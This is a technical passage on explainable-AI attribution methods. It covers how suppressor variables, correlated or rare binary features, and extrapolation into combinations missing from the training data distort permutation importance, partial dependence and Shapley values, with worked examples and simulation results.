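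Arah (2008) argued in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox* that the choice between the two figures depends on what causes what. Suppose B is a drug that doctors give only to patients with a severe disease, A. The disease raises the risk with or without the drug, so the analyst should compare patients who all have the disease, as the toggle effect does. Now suppose the table of counts is the same, but B is a mutation that always causes the disease, which other patients get for other reasons. The risk from the disease is then part of the harm done by the mutation, and holding A fixed leaves that harm out.

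### Suppressor variables

Suppressor variables are a more extreme case than B, because they have no association with the outcome at all. A research group led by Stefan Haufe in Berlin has used suppressors to test many explanation methods. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (XAI stands for explainable AI), begin with two features:

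$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

The signal z is 1 or −1 and equals the outcome y, while η is noise unrelated to y. In the earlier thermometer example, x₁ would be the reading and x₂ the error caused by a warm room. A model that uses only x₂ can do no better than chance. But the best linear model gives x₁ weight 1 and x₂ weight −1, because x₁ − x₂ = z + η − η = z, which predicts the outcome perfectly.

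In the general version, the noise in x₁ need not equal x₂. The noise in the two features has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c. The best weights are then

$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c\,s_1/s_2)^2}}$$

The factor α only scales the weights so that their squares add up to 1. The fraction cs₁/s₂ is the amount of noise to expect in x₁ for each unit of x₂, and the model subtracts this expected noise from x₁. If the noise is positively correlated, the suppressor gets a negative weight, and if it is uncorrelated, the weight is zero.

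A suppressor can have a larger weight than the informative feature. With c = −0.8, s₁ = 1 and s₂² = 0.15, the formula gives 0.44 for the informative feature and 0.90 for the suppressor. Ranking the features by weight would put the suppressor first, even though it is unrelated to the outcome.

Wilming and colleagues then worked out what common explanation methods would give for this model. For permutation importance, measured as the expected rise in squared error, the results are

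$$VI_1 = 2\alpha + 2\alpha^2c^2s_1^2, \qquad VI_2 = 2\alpha^2c^2s_1^2$$

Shuffling x₂ raises the error because the model then subtracts the wrong record's noise. In the numerical example, the importances are 1.11 for x₁ and 0.24 for x₂. Permutation importance always ranks the informative feature first here, by a margin of 2α, but it assigns the suppressor zero importance only if c is zero.

The partial dependence plots are straight lines:

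$$PD_1(x_1) = \alpha x_1, \qquad PD_2(x_2) = -\alpha\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}\,x_2$$

When c is positive, the second line slopes downwards, so a higher x₂ appears to make the outcome less likely. Shapley values with marginal replacement give the same two expressions, since both features average zero. LIME's coefficients are roughly proportional to the weights. Shapley values with conditional replacement are also non-zero for the suppressor.

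The same thing can happen with binary features. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) describes a function that is 0 when both features are absent, 5 with only the first, −3 with only the second and 2 with both. Suppose that 80% of the records with the second feature also have the first, compared with 20% of those without it. The average result is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−3) = 1 among records with the second feature, and 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 1 among the rest. The second feature has no association with the result, although its toggle effect is −3 in every record.

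Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how strange this can look to a reader. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. The measured glucose G follows the equation

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has no connection with diabetes, which 15% of patients have. But for a measured glucose of 129, the equation implies a probability of diabetes of about 91% if C is 35, 15% if C is 60 and 0.3% if C is 85. A large breakfast accounts for the high reading, so diabetes becomes a less likely explanation. An analyst who changes C in the model and leaves G fixed will find that eating more carbohydrate "lowers" the risk of diabetes.

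A feature that is a real warning sign can reverse in the same way B does. Martin and Haufe simulated patients for whom a high body mass index (BMI) was associated with a higher risk of diabetes. Shapley values based on the probability of diabetes given the known features nevertheless gave high BMI a negative direction. BMI's contribution was positive when it was the first feature added, but became negative in some cases where blood glucose or long-term blood sugar was already known, because a high BMI offered another explanation for high sugar.

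### Methods that give the suppressor zero

Wilming and colleagues found several methods that give the suppressor an attribution of exactly zero in their example. All of them use the correlation between features in the data as well as the model.

An M-plot shows the average prediction among records that actually have a given value of the feature, whereas partial dependence writes that value into every record. The feature importance ranking measure (FIRM) is the standard deviation of those averages. A third method, called Pattern, uses the covariance between the feature and the model's output. For the suppressor this is

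$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_2, f) = \alpha\,c\,s_1 s_2 - \alpha\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}\,s_2^2 = 0$$

The first term comes from the noise that x₂ shares with x₁, and the second from the model's correction for it. The two terms cancel because the correction removes exactly the part of x₁ that x₂ can predict. Shapley values that divide up R², the share of variation a model explains, also give the suppressor zero if the analyst calculates them from the full model alone, but not if the analyst trains a separate model for each set of features.

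These methods would also change the sign for B. An M-plot rises by 11.9 points because it measures the association instead of the toggle effect. A reader who wanted to know what B adds once A is known would get the wrong answer.

The Berlin group has since tried to extend the idea to non-linear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) starts from a local linear explanation, such as LIME's, and converts its weights in a similar way to Pattern. On a benchmark of non-linear tasks, this method assigned importance to uninformative features less often than the other methods tested.

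Martin and Haufe's version of Shapley values instead treats the other features as though an experimenter had set them, which removes the misleading link between breakfast and diabetes. Breakfast then gets a value of zero, and BMI gets a positive direction. In real data on protein levels, the protein PKC had a slightly positive association with the target protein. Ordinary Shapley values for PKC were mixed or negative, but the new version kept the positive direction. The method requires the analyst to know which features influence which, and Martin and Haufe acknowledge that this is usually hard to establish.

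### Should a suppressor count as important?

In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that an explanation should give a feature non-zero importance only if the feature is associated with the outcome. They call this the statistical association property. The group's 2021 paper, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, had already proposed it as a prerequisite for importance.

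The argument starts from the ways people use explanations. A doctor compares the highlighted features with medical knowledge, a biologist looks for genes related to a disease, and a hospital looks for something it can treat. All three assume that a highlighted feature is related to the outcome. If the feature is a suppressor, the doctor may reject a good model, the biologist may pursue a gene unrelated to the disease, and the hospital may treat something that has no effect on the patient.

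A feature can matter without being associated with the target on its own, like each coin in the earlier example of two coin flips. Martin and Haufe accept that looking at one feature at a time is therefore not enough.

The opposing view is that the model does use the suppressor, so an explanation that gives it zero misdescribes the model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, made this argument about Shapley values in general, without discussing suppressors. For example, a person refused a loan wants to know which inputs to the bank's model led to the refusal. Chen and colleagues think most applications of explainable AI are of this kind, except for work such as cancer research, where scientists care more about the biology than about any particular model.

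Haufe and colleagues reply that it is unclear what "using" a feature means. In one of their examples, x₁ = y − x₂, and the best model adds the two features, so its output is always y. If x₂ changes in the world, x₁ changes by the opposite amount and the prediction stays the same. The prediction changes only if someone edits x₂ in the model's input and leaves x₁ alone, as a perturbation-based explanation does.

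This matters when the feature is an attribute such as sex or race. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model may give weight to such an attribute solely to remove its influence from other features. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) shows that such a model can be fair by one common definition and unfair by another. The model can satisfy demographic parity, which requires predictions to be statistically independent of the attribute, but it fails a test that changes only the attribute and checks whether the prediction changes.

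Raskutti and colleagues treat these as separate questions and define an irrelevant feature differently for each. The table applies four of their definitions to the simple suppressor x₂ and to B.

| Question | Suppressor x₂ | B in the invented data |
|---|---|---|
| Is the feature associated with the outcome by itself? | No | Yes, +11.9 points |
| Does it add information when the other feature is known? | Yes | Yes, −10 points among records with A |
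| Does the prediction change if only this input changes? | Yes | Yes, −10 points for a record with A |
| Would changing the feature in the world change the outcome? | No | The data cannot show this |

A developer who wants to know what will happen if the room temperature sensor breaks is asking the third question, and can answer it with a toggle effect or partial dependence plot. Haufe and colleagues have the stronger argument when a doctor compares directions with medical knowledge. That knowledge mostly concerns the first and fourth questions, so a negative sign for a warm room or for B does not show that the model is wrong.

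An attribution can be defended as faithful to the model only if it reflects what the model learned. A toggle effect does so by construction, but other methods may not. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs, adding watermarks to some of the pictures. Five attribution methods highlighted the watermarks in test images even when the model had never seen one in training. Whether watermarks predicted the animal in the training data explained at most 3% of the variation in how strongly the methods highlighted them. These methods were designed for neural networks and mostly do not work by toggling features, so the result does not directly apply to tables of binary features.

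### How correlation makes coefficients unstable

A feature's effect with the others held fixed is also harder to estimate than its association, as *xplainfi* (2026), a description of a software package for feature importance, notes. For a linear regression on two features, the variance of feature j's estimated coefficient is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat b_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,v_j} \times \frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

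Here n is the number of records, v is the variance of the feature, σ² is the variance of the outcome around the regression's predictions, and r is the correlation between the two features. The first fraction is the variance the coefficient would have if the features were uncorrelated. The second, the variance inflation factor, arises because the regression can estimate a feature's separate effect only from the part of its variation that the other feature cannot predict, and that part is 1 − r² of the total.

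| Correlation between the features | Variance multiplied by | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| 0.90 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.98 | 25 | 5.0 |

Suppose two features are near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.98, and their correlations with the outcome are 0.30 and 0.28. If all the variables are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, Nickerson and Brown's formula gives the second feature a coefficient of

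$$\frac{0.28 - 0.30 \times 0.98}{1 - 0.98^2} \approx -0.35$$

The first feature's coefficient is +0.65 and the second's is negative, even though the two features are almost identical and have almost the same correlation with the outcome. If those two correlations were swapped, the signs would be swapped too.

In a sample of 100 records, each coefficient would have a standard error of nearly 0.5, so neither sign would be reliable. Their sum, 0.29, would have a standard error of only about 0.1. The data show fairly clearly what happens when both features rise together, which is common, but not what happens when only one does, which is the case the toggle effect measures.

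With binary features, the sign of a toggle effect can depend on a handful of records. Suppose 295 of 1,000 records have both features, five have only the first, five have only the second, and the rest have neither. The correlation is again 0.98. Suppose also that 40% of the records with both features are positive, along with one of the five with only the first and three of the five with only the second. For a record with both, switching off the first feature raises the prediction from 40% to 60%, so its toggle effect is −20 points. Switching off the second lowers the prediction to 20%, so its toggle effect is +20 points. If one more record with only the first feature had been positive, and one fewer with only the second, both effects would have been zero.

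When two features are exactly equal, the data contain no information about their separate effects. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of an outcome that equals both features. A model could use only the second feature or take half of each, and its predictions on real records would be the same. Weights of 3 and −2 would also work, so even the signs are arbitrary. With a ridge penalty, each weight would be one half, since that split has the smallest sum of squares. Other models may end up with different weights each time an analyst retrains them, which can change the ranking of the features.

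### Why imbalance hides dependence

Analysts often look for such problems by listing pairs of highly correlated features. This works for near-duplicates but can miss a rare feature that never occurs without a common one, such as B, whose correlation with A is only 0.31.

No higher correlation is possible at these prevalences. The covariance of two binary features is the share of records that have both, minus the product of their prevalences. The share with both cannot be larger than the prevalence of the rarer feature. If B is the rarer one, the covariance is therefore at most p_B − p_A p_B, where p is the prevalence. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the highest possible correlation:

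$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_B\,(1-p_A)}{p_A\,(1-p_B)}}$$

For prevalences of 30% and 4%, this is the square root of 0.028/0.288, or 0.31. The table shows how the maximum falls as B becomes rarer and A stays at 30%. In every row, all the records with B also have A.

| Prevalence of B | Correlation with A | Variance inflation factor |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.00 | infinite |
| 15% | 0.64 | 1.70 |
| 4% | 0.31 | 1.11 |
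| 1% | 0.15 | 1.02 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 1.00 |

An analyst who flags correlations above 0.7 would miss the link between A and B unless B's prevalence exceeded 17%, even though B never occurs without A. Most records lack B, including 260 that have A, and those 260 mismatches keep the correlation low.

The variance inflation factor does not reveal the missing combination either. Its value of 1.11 is correct, since correlation with A adds only about 5% to the standard error of B's coefficient. B's effect is uncertain mainly because B is rare. But the factor measures only precision, so a value close to 1 does not mean that the data contain every combination of the two features. A table of counts for A and B shows the empty cell.

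When two rare features never occur together, the pattern is even harder to detect. If each has a prevalence of 4%, their correlation is only −0.04. The pattern may reflect a rule, such as doctors never combining two drugs, or it may be an accident. If the features were independent, an average of 1.6 records in 1,000 would have both, and about 20% of samples of 1,000 records would contain no such record. In either case, an analyst who switches on one feature in a record that has the other is testing the model on a combination absent from its training data.

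## Simulations with a known answer: predictions for combinations the training data lack

The training data contain no records with B but without A, so they do not determine the prediction for that combination, f(0, 1). When an analyst switches A off in a record with both features, the toggle effect of A is 0.30 − f(0, 1). This effect therefore depends on the type of model.

### Four models that agree on the training data

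Suppose an analyst fits four models to the invented data. Each predicts 10% for records with neither feature, 40% for records with A alone and 30% for records with both.

An additive probability model starts from 10% and applies B's effect of −10 points, so it predicts 0% for B without A. A logistic regression without an interaction term applies B's odds ratio instead. The odds are 1/9 for a record with neither feature, and the odds ratio is 9/14 (the 0.64 calculated earlier), which gives

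$$\text{odds}(0,1) = \frac{1}{9} \times \frac{9}{14} = \frac{1}{14}, \qquad f(0,1) = \frac{1/14}{1 + 1/14} = \frac{1}{15} \approx 6.7\%$$

A decision tree that splits on A first puts the 700 records without A in one branch. None of them has B, so the tree cannot divide that branch further and predicts 10% for any record without A. A tree that splits on B first puts the 40 records with B in one branch. All of them have A, so it predicts 30% for any record with B.

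| Model | Prediction for B without A | Toggle effect of A, record with both | Average toggle effect of B, all records | Shapley value of B, record with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0% | +30 points | −10 points | −9.6 points |
| Logistic | 6.7% | +23.3 points | −5.3 points | −7.3 points |
| Tree, A first | 10% | +20 points | −3 points | −6.1 points |
| Tree, B first | 30% | 0 points | +11 points | +0.9 points |

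The toggle effect of B for a record with both features is −10 points in all four models. Depending on the model, A either raises the prediction by 30 points or has no effect. The average toggle effect of B, which a partial dependence plot shows, also changes sign between models because 70% of the queries with B present fall in the empty cell.

Permutation importance is also sensitive to the prediction for the empty cell, even though shuffling B moves only about 28 of the 1,000 records there. In the tree that splits on B first, those records account for about 70% of B's importance, measured by squared error. B's total importance in that tree is more than three times as high as in the tree that splits on A first.

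Held-out accuracy cannot show which model to prefer if the held-out records contain only the three familiar combinations, because all four models make the same predictions on them. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, make the same point about Shapley values with marginal replacement. They add that someone could exploit this by changing a biased model only where real data are scarce until its explanation looks unbiased.

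Adding an interaction term to a linear model does not determine the prediction for the empty cell either. The term is the product of A and B, which equals B in every training record, so the data determine only the sum of the coefficients for B and the product, here −0.10. If the software drops the product, the prediction is 0%. If it drops B, the prediction is 10%. A small ridge penalty splits the effect equally and gives about 5%. Coefficients of +0.50 for B and −0.60 for the product would fit the training data just as well and give 60%.

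### Ten features with known coefficients

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true relationship, so they can check an explanation against it. Simulation studies had repeatedly found that permutation importance overrates correlated features in random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Hooker and Mentch set out to explain why, and believed they were the first to attribute the problem explicitly to extrapolation.

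They generated outcomes from ten features:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \varepsilon$$

Every feature was spread evenly between 0 and 1. The noise ε had a standard deviation of 0.1, which they kept small to make the pattern easier to see. All the features were independent except x₁ and x₂, which had a correlation of 0 in one version and 0.9 in the other. For each version they generated 2,000 records and trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear regression. They then ranked the features by permutation importance and averaged the ranks over 50 runs (the caption of their chart gives 10).

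The correct ranking follows from a formula that they proved for linear regression. With b as the fitted coefficient, the expected permutation importance of feature j per record is

$$2\,b_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j)$$

The earlier formula for a binary feature, 2b²p(1−p), is a special case of the general formula, because a binary feature has variance p(1−p). The general formula does not depend on correlation with other features. For the ten features, it gives about b²/6, or 0.17 for each of x₁ to x₅, 0.24 for x₉ and 0.38 for x₁₀. The first five features should therefore tie, with x₉ and x₁₀ above them.

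All three types of model produced this ranking when the features were independent. At a correlation of 0.9, only the linear regression did. The random forest and the neural network ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above x₉, which has a larger one.

Hooker and Mentch then tested whether more data would help. They lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8, tried seven correlations between 0 and 0.9, and trained on between 100 and 5,000 records. In small samples, even a weak correlation made the pair look more important than features with a coefficient of 1. As the sample grew, this error disappeared when the correlation was weak but only shrank when it was strong. With strong correlations, the pair's average rank, counted from the least important feature, never fell below 5, while the coefficients imply a rank of 4.

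### How forests and neural networks extrapolate

A smaller simulation shows the mechanism. Hooker and Mentch generated 200 records of two features, x₁ and x₂, with a correlation of 0.9. The outcome was x₁ plus noise, so x₂ had no effect on it. They trained a random forest on these records and repeated the simulation 100 times.

The records lie in a narrow band along the diagonal, where x₁ and x₂ are both low, both medium or both high. Shuffling x₂ scatters them over the whole square. A record that had two low values might now have a low x₁ and a high x₂, which puts it in a corner with no training data.

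A tree predicts the average outcome of the training records in the leaf where the query lands. With two features, each leaf is a rectangle, and one that covers the empty corner must reach the diagonal band to contain any records. In some trees it reaches records where both features are low and the prediction is about right, while in others it reaches records where both are high and the prediction is far too high. The forest's averaged prediction rises with x₂, so this irrelevant feature appears to have an important positive effect. Among the real records, the forest's predictions depended almost entirely on x₁.

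Trees split on x₂ because it is a good substitute for x₁ and because a forest usually considers only a random subset of the features at each split. The same would happen with A and B. A single tree able to consider both features would split on A first because A separates the outcomes better. With two features, a forest normally considers only one, chosen at random, at each split, so about half of its trees would split on B first. If the trees keep splitting until they have separated the observed combinations, the forest predicts about 20% for the empty cell, midway between the two trees in the table. Its partial dependence plot then shows B raising the prediction by 4 points on average, while the Shapley value of B for a record with both features is −2.6 points.

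Leaf averaging explains how an irrelevant feature gains importance, but in the ten-feature simulation both correlated features affected the outcome and both gained importance. As a further reason, Hooker and Mentch suggest that x₁ and x₂ have a strong combined effect on the outcome because they rise together, so the trees split on them more often. These extra splits reduce a bias at the edges of the data, where leaves extend inwards and make the predictions too flat.

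Neural networks have a different problem, which Hooker and Mentch showed by training 100 of them on two-feature data of the same kind. The networks' predictions agreed closely where there were records and diverged sharply elsewhere. Hooker and Mentch compare this to fitting a high-degree polynomial, a curve that can pass close to every data point and swing wildly beyond them. Permutation importance then rises because predictions that are too high and predictions that are too low both add to the squared error. If a network's prediction for a shuffled record equals the correct value plus a random error with a variance of 0.05, the expected squared error rises by 0.05, even for an irrelevant feature.

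A forest tends to give a feature the same direction of effect as its correlated partner, and will do so again if the analyst retrains it. A network may give the feature a positive effect in one training run and a negative effect in the next. Retraining with a new random seed can therefore expose the network's error but not the forest's.

### Later simulations

Hooker and Mentch published an expanded version with Zhou, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, in a peer-reviewed statistics journal in 2021. In the subtitle, they write that variable importance "requires at least one more model", referring to remedies such as refitting without the feature.

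In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the ten-feature simulation 50 times and confirmed only part of the original result. At a correlation of 0.9, the random forest again exaggerated the importance of x₁ and x₂, but the neural network's scores, like the linear regression's, stayed close to those for independent features.

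Their network had learned the relationship almost perfectly. Its average squared error on new records was about 0.01, the variance of the noise and therefore the lowest error any model could achieve. The forest's error was 0.12. Because the network had learned an almost straight-line relationship, it probably continues that line into the empty corners and predicts correctly there too. The 2019 result for neural networks may therefore depend on how the researcher trains them, while the result for forests follows from how trees make predictions.

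However, a model that predicts well can still produce extreme explanations. Borgonovo and colleagues also trained three models on the Boston Housing data, which describe 506 areas by 13 features such as property tax and crime. A linear regression with interactions between pairs of features predicted best on test data, with an R² of 0.92, against 0.85 for a neural network and 0.80 for a random forest. Yet its explanations were the most extreme. Shuffling the feature for large residential plots raised its squared error by about 220, although the variance of the house prices was only 84. When the researchers allowed only replacement values that fitted the other features, the increase fell to 0.72.

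The Shapley values were equally strange. In thousands of dollars, one record had an actual price of 8.8 and a predicted price of 6.0, but the attribution for property tax was +448. The calculation had included feature combinations for which the model predicted a price of around −1,000. An interaction term multiplies two features, so an unusual pair of values can make it very large. The random forest was the least affected of the three models because its trees can only return averages of outcomes in the training data. Its extrapolations may be biased, but they cannot fall outside the range of those outcomes.

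Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, measured extrapolation in random forests directly. They calculated each shuffled record's average distance from the training records in the same leaves, and compared it with the distance after shuffling an independent random feature they had added to the data. For two features with a correlation of 0.75, the distances were clearly larger than for the random feature (p ≤ 0.0002). For a group of features with correlations of 0.25, the distances were not clearly larger, and the importance scores were hardly inflated.

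Another simulation tested two uncorrelated features, the sine and cosine of a random angle. Each value of one leaves only two possible values for the other, so shuffling either feature moves most records off the circle that contains all the data. The forest extrapolated and the importance scores were inflated, as they were for the correlated pair. The distance measure became unreliable when there were many features and few records, because all the records were far apart.

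### Which answer counts as correct

A researcher who knows the true relationship still has to decide what a correct importance score would be. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, calculated several scores for a linear model that is known exactly. If x₁ has a coefficient of β, a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ with x₂, the expected permutation importance of x₁ is

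$$\text{ordinary shuffling: } 2\beta^2, \qquad \text{shuffling that respects the correlation: } 2\beta^2(1-\rho^2)$$

Ordinary shuffling gives a permutation importance score that depends only on the feature's coefficient, however correlated the features are. The score becomes unreliable only when an analyst has to estimate the model from data and the estimate extrapolates badly.

At a correlation of 0.9, the second formula gives a score only 19% as large as the first. Hooker and Mentch judged their results against the coefficients, so by their standard x₁ should score about 0.17 in the ten-feature simulation. Borgonovo and colleagues wanted to measure only the information a feature does not share with others, so their correct value is 0.03. By that standard, x₁ scores too high even in the linear regression and the accurate neural network.

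Foote and Krizanc also used the correlation-respecting score as their standard. At their correlation of 0.75, ordinary shuffling would give more than twice that score even in a perfect linear model. Part of the inflation they report therefore comes from comparing two different quantities. This does not affect their distances, which show where the shuffled records landed regardless of which score is correct.

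Knowing how the data were generated also does not reveal what a model learned from them. *DECAF* (You, 2026) added two binary features to a data set about forest cover. One was a context, and changing it preserved the other feature's effect in some versions of the data, removed it in others and reversed it in others. The study trained 135 linear, tree-based and neural classifiers, and some of those trained on data with a reversal learned only that the effect disappeared. In another set of tasks, the feature had almost no effect in the usual context but could matter in the other one, and logistic regression gave it an effect in the usual context as well. A logistic regression without an interaction term must assign the feature the same odds ratio in both contexts.

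The irrelevant feature in Hooker and Mentch's forest, x₂, is a similar case. The forest's predictions change with x₂ in the empty corners, so the importance score describes the forest correctly, even though x₂ had no effect on the outcomes.

Some combinations have no correct prediction, such as B without A when B means pregnant and A means female. Mase, Owen and Seiler point out in *Variable Importance Without Impossible Data* that mixing values from different records can produce inputs that are unlikely, physically impossible or logically impossible. In the ten-feature simulation, a low x₁ with a high x₂ is only unlikely, and the formula still gives the right outcome for it.

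### From continuous features to rare binary ones

The simulations by Hooker and Mentch and by Foote and Krizanc, and the repetition by Borgonovo and colleagues, used continuous features and measured importance, which doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. The mechanism also applies to binary features, as the table of four models shows, but some of the reassuring results do not.

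Foote and Krizanc found little extrapolation at a correlation of 0.25. The correlation between A and B is only slightly higher, at 0.31, but the risk of extrapolation also depends on the type of feature. When two continuous features have a correlation of about this size, records are still spread over the whole range of combinations, including low values of one with high values of the other. Between a common binary feature and a rare one, the same correlation can mean that a combination never occurs.

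Larger samples may not help either. Hooker and Mentch found that the error from weak correlations disappeared with more data, because the additional records included more of the rare combinations. But if doctors prescribe drug B only to patients with disease A, even a million records will include no one who takes drug B without having disease A.

However, when a feature is rare, the overall importance score may change little in absolute terms, even when the average toggle effect reverses direction. This is because only 2.8% of the invented records land in the empty cell when the analyst shuffles A or B, whereas shuffling strongly correlated continuous features sends many records into empty regions.

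These simulations cannot show how often explanations go wrong in practice. Hooker and Mentch chose a high correlation and little noise so that the error would be visible. To estimate how often it occurs, researchers would have to survey real data sets and models, count the queries that fall in empty cells, and measure how much the predictions there differ between models that fit equally well.

### Held-out records in an empty cell

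So far the analyst has created the unfamiliar combinations by changing a record. But a held-out record may already have B without A, in which case the model's prediction for the unchanged record is an extrapolation.

This can easily happen if the combination is rare but possible. Suppose one person in 1,000 has B without A. A training set of 1,000 records then has a 37% chance of containing no such person, and a held-out set of 250 has a 22% chance of containing at least one. If the share were 0.3%, those chances would be about 5% and 53%. The held-out set is more likely to contain the combination if its records come from elsewhere, such as a hospital that also gives drug B to patients without disease A.

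For this record, the four models' predictions range from 0% to 30%. Switching B off gives the combination with neither feature, which is well documented in the training data and for which all four models predict 10%. The toggle effect of B is therefore −10 points in the additive model, −3.3 in the logistic regression, zero in the tree that splits on A first and +20 in the tree that splits on B first. A rule that allows only changes leading to familiar combinations would not prevent this problem, because the unfamiliar combination is in the original record.

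Permutation importance can be negative. Suppose the outcome for this record is 0 and the model is the tree that splits on B first. The model predicts 30%, which gives a squared error of 0.09. Shuffling will almost certainly replace B with 0, which lowers the prediction to 10% and the squared error to 0.01. Shuffling B improves the prediction here because the model's original extrapolation was poor.

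The held-out outcomes are evidence about the empty cell, but there are usually too few to choose between the models. For example, if three held-out records have B without A and all three are negative, that fits the additive model's prediction of 0%, but it would also happen 34% of the time if the true rate were 30%.

Nothing in the model's output indicates that the query is unusual. The tree that splits on A first predicts 10% from a leaf with 700 training records. That looks like ample evidence, although none of the 700 has B. An analyst who checks only the leaf's size will miss this, but Foote and Krizanc's distance measure would show that every record in the leaf differs from the query.

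With many features, almost every new record has a combination that the training data lack. Twenty binary features have over a million possible combinations, and 1,000 training records can cover at most 1,000 of them. This does little harm if the features' effects add up, because the model can learn each effect from other combinations. It matters when one feature's effect depends on another and the two never occur together in the training data or, as with B, one never occurs without the other.

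## Whether replacement values should respect the correlations between features

Marginal replacement gives the model combinations of feature values that don't appear in the training data. Conditional replacement avoids these combinations by drawing values only from records that match the kept features. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about which method an explanation should use. For the record with A=1 and B=1, the choice can change the sign of B's Shapley value.

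### B's Shapley value under each rule

Let c be the model's prediction for B without A. No training example has this combination, so the training data do not determine c. The Shapley calculation needs four average predictions, one for each set of known features.

| Known features | Marginal replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| A | 0.396 | 0.387 |
| B | 0.09 + 0.7c | 0.300 |
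| A and B | 0.300 | 0.300 |

The marginal averages come from the earlier calculations, and c stands for f(0, 1). When only A is known, conditional replacement draws B from the 300 records with A, of which 13.3% have B, and the average prediction is 116/300. When only B is known, it draws A from the 40 records with B, all of which have A, so the average does not depend on c.

Averaging B's contributions over the two orders gives:

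$$\phi_B^{\text{marginal}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.09 + 0.7c - 0.186) + (0.30 - 0.396)\big] = 0.35c - 0.096$$

$$\phi_B^{\text{conditional}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.30 - 0.186) + (0.30 - 0.387)\big] \approx +0.014$$

The marginal value turns positive once c exceeds about 0.27. For the four models that agree on the training data, it ranges from −9.6 to +0.9 percentage points, while the conditional value is +1.4 points for all four.

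That agreement does not make the positive sign reliable. If 11 of the 40 records with B had been positive instead of 12, the conditional value would have been −0.9 points. The conditional value has a standard error of almost 7 points, about the same as the other estimates of B's effect, because they all depend on the same 40 records.

B's Shapley value of +1.4 points also combines the credit B shares with A and B's own negative effect. The decision tree from earlier, whose minimum leaf size stops it from splitting on B, predicts 38.67% for every record with A and 10% for the rest. Conditional replacement still gives B +10.03 points in that tree, because knowing that a record has B reveals that it has A. In the model that does use B, having B lowers the prediction from the pooled 38.67% to 30%, a drop of 8.67 points. B's value is positive because the shared credit exceeds this drop by 1.4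 points.

### The case for conditional replacement

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) say that v(S) should represent the prediction when an observer knows only the features in S. The conditional average is the natural choice because it has the smallest expected squared error. They warn that assuming that features are independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a simple linear model.

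In the invented data, an observer who knows only that a record has B should guess a prediction of 30%, which would be right for all 40 such records. With marginal replacement, the guess is 9% for the additive model and 16% for the tree that splits on A first, and neither figure matches the predictions for any group of records with B.

Marginal replacement can also create impossible records, such as the pregnant men in the earlier example. Sarpong and Commey summarise Aas and colleagues as arguing that querying the model on such records can give highly correlated features implausibly large attributions, like the +448 for property tax in the Boston housing data.

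Frye and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2020. Yeh and colleagues illustrate it with an image classifier that tends to label images with many random black pixels as "dog". If an explanation method removes pixels by turning them black, its attributions for a real picture of a dog will partly reflect this tendency.

A model could also be deliberately trained to behave differently on unrealistic records. Yeh and colleagues trained a neural network to predict income from census data, with a built-in bias that depended on sex. They then retrained it to reverse the effect of sex on unrealistic records, while keeping over 99% of its predictions on test records the same. Under marginal replacement, the average attribution for sex became negative. Under two versions of conditional replacement, it fell by more than half, so conditional replacement gave some protection but did not prevent the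 manipulation. In practice, an analyst has to estimate which values occur together, and an imperfect estimate still produces some unrealistic records.

Conditional replacement still relies on the model's prediction in the empty cell when the record being explained lies there. For a held-out record with B but not A, that prediction is c, and B's conditional Shapley value is 0.5c + 0.007. This value is positive for every possible c, even in the additive model, where B lowers every prediction by 10 points.

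### Credit for features the model ignores

Janzing and colleagues reduce the opposing case to two binary features that are always equal, each present in half the records. The model returns the first and ignores the second. Under conditional replacement, the Shapley value of the ignored feature is

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}) + 0\big] = \frac{x_1}{2} - \frac{1}{4}$$

Under conditional replacement, the ignored feature contributes x₁ − ½ when it is added first, because it reveals the other feature's value, and nothing when it is added second. For a record with both features, averaging over the two orders gives each feature +0.25. Marginal replacement gives the ignored feature zero and the other feature +0.5.

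Shapley values can therefore give credit to a feature the model does not use, although people often associate them with a guarantee that this won't happen. The mathematics is still correct because, as Janzing and colleagues explain, the guarantee applies to the function v, which changes when the unused feature becomes known even though the model's output does not depend on that feature.

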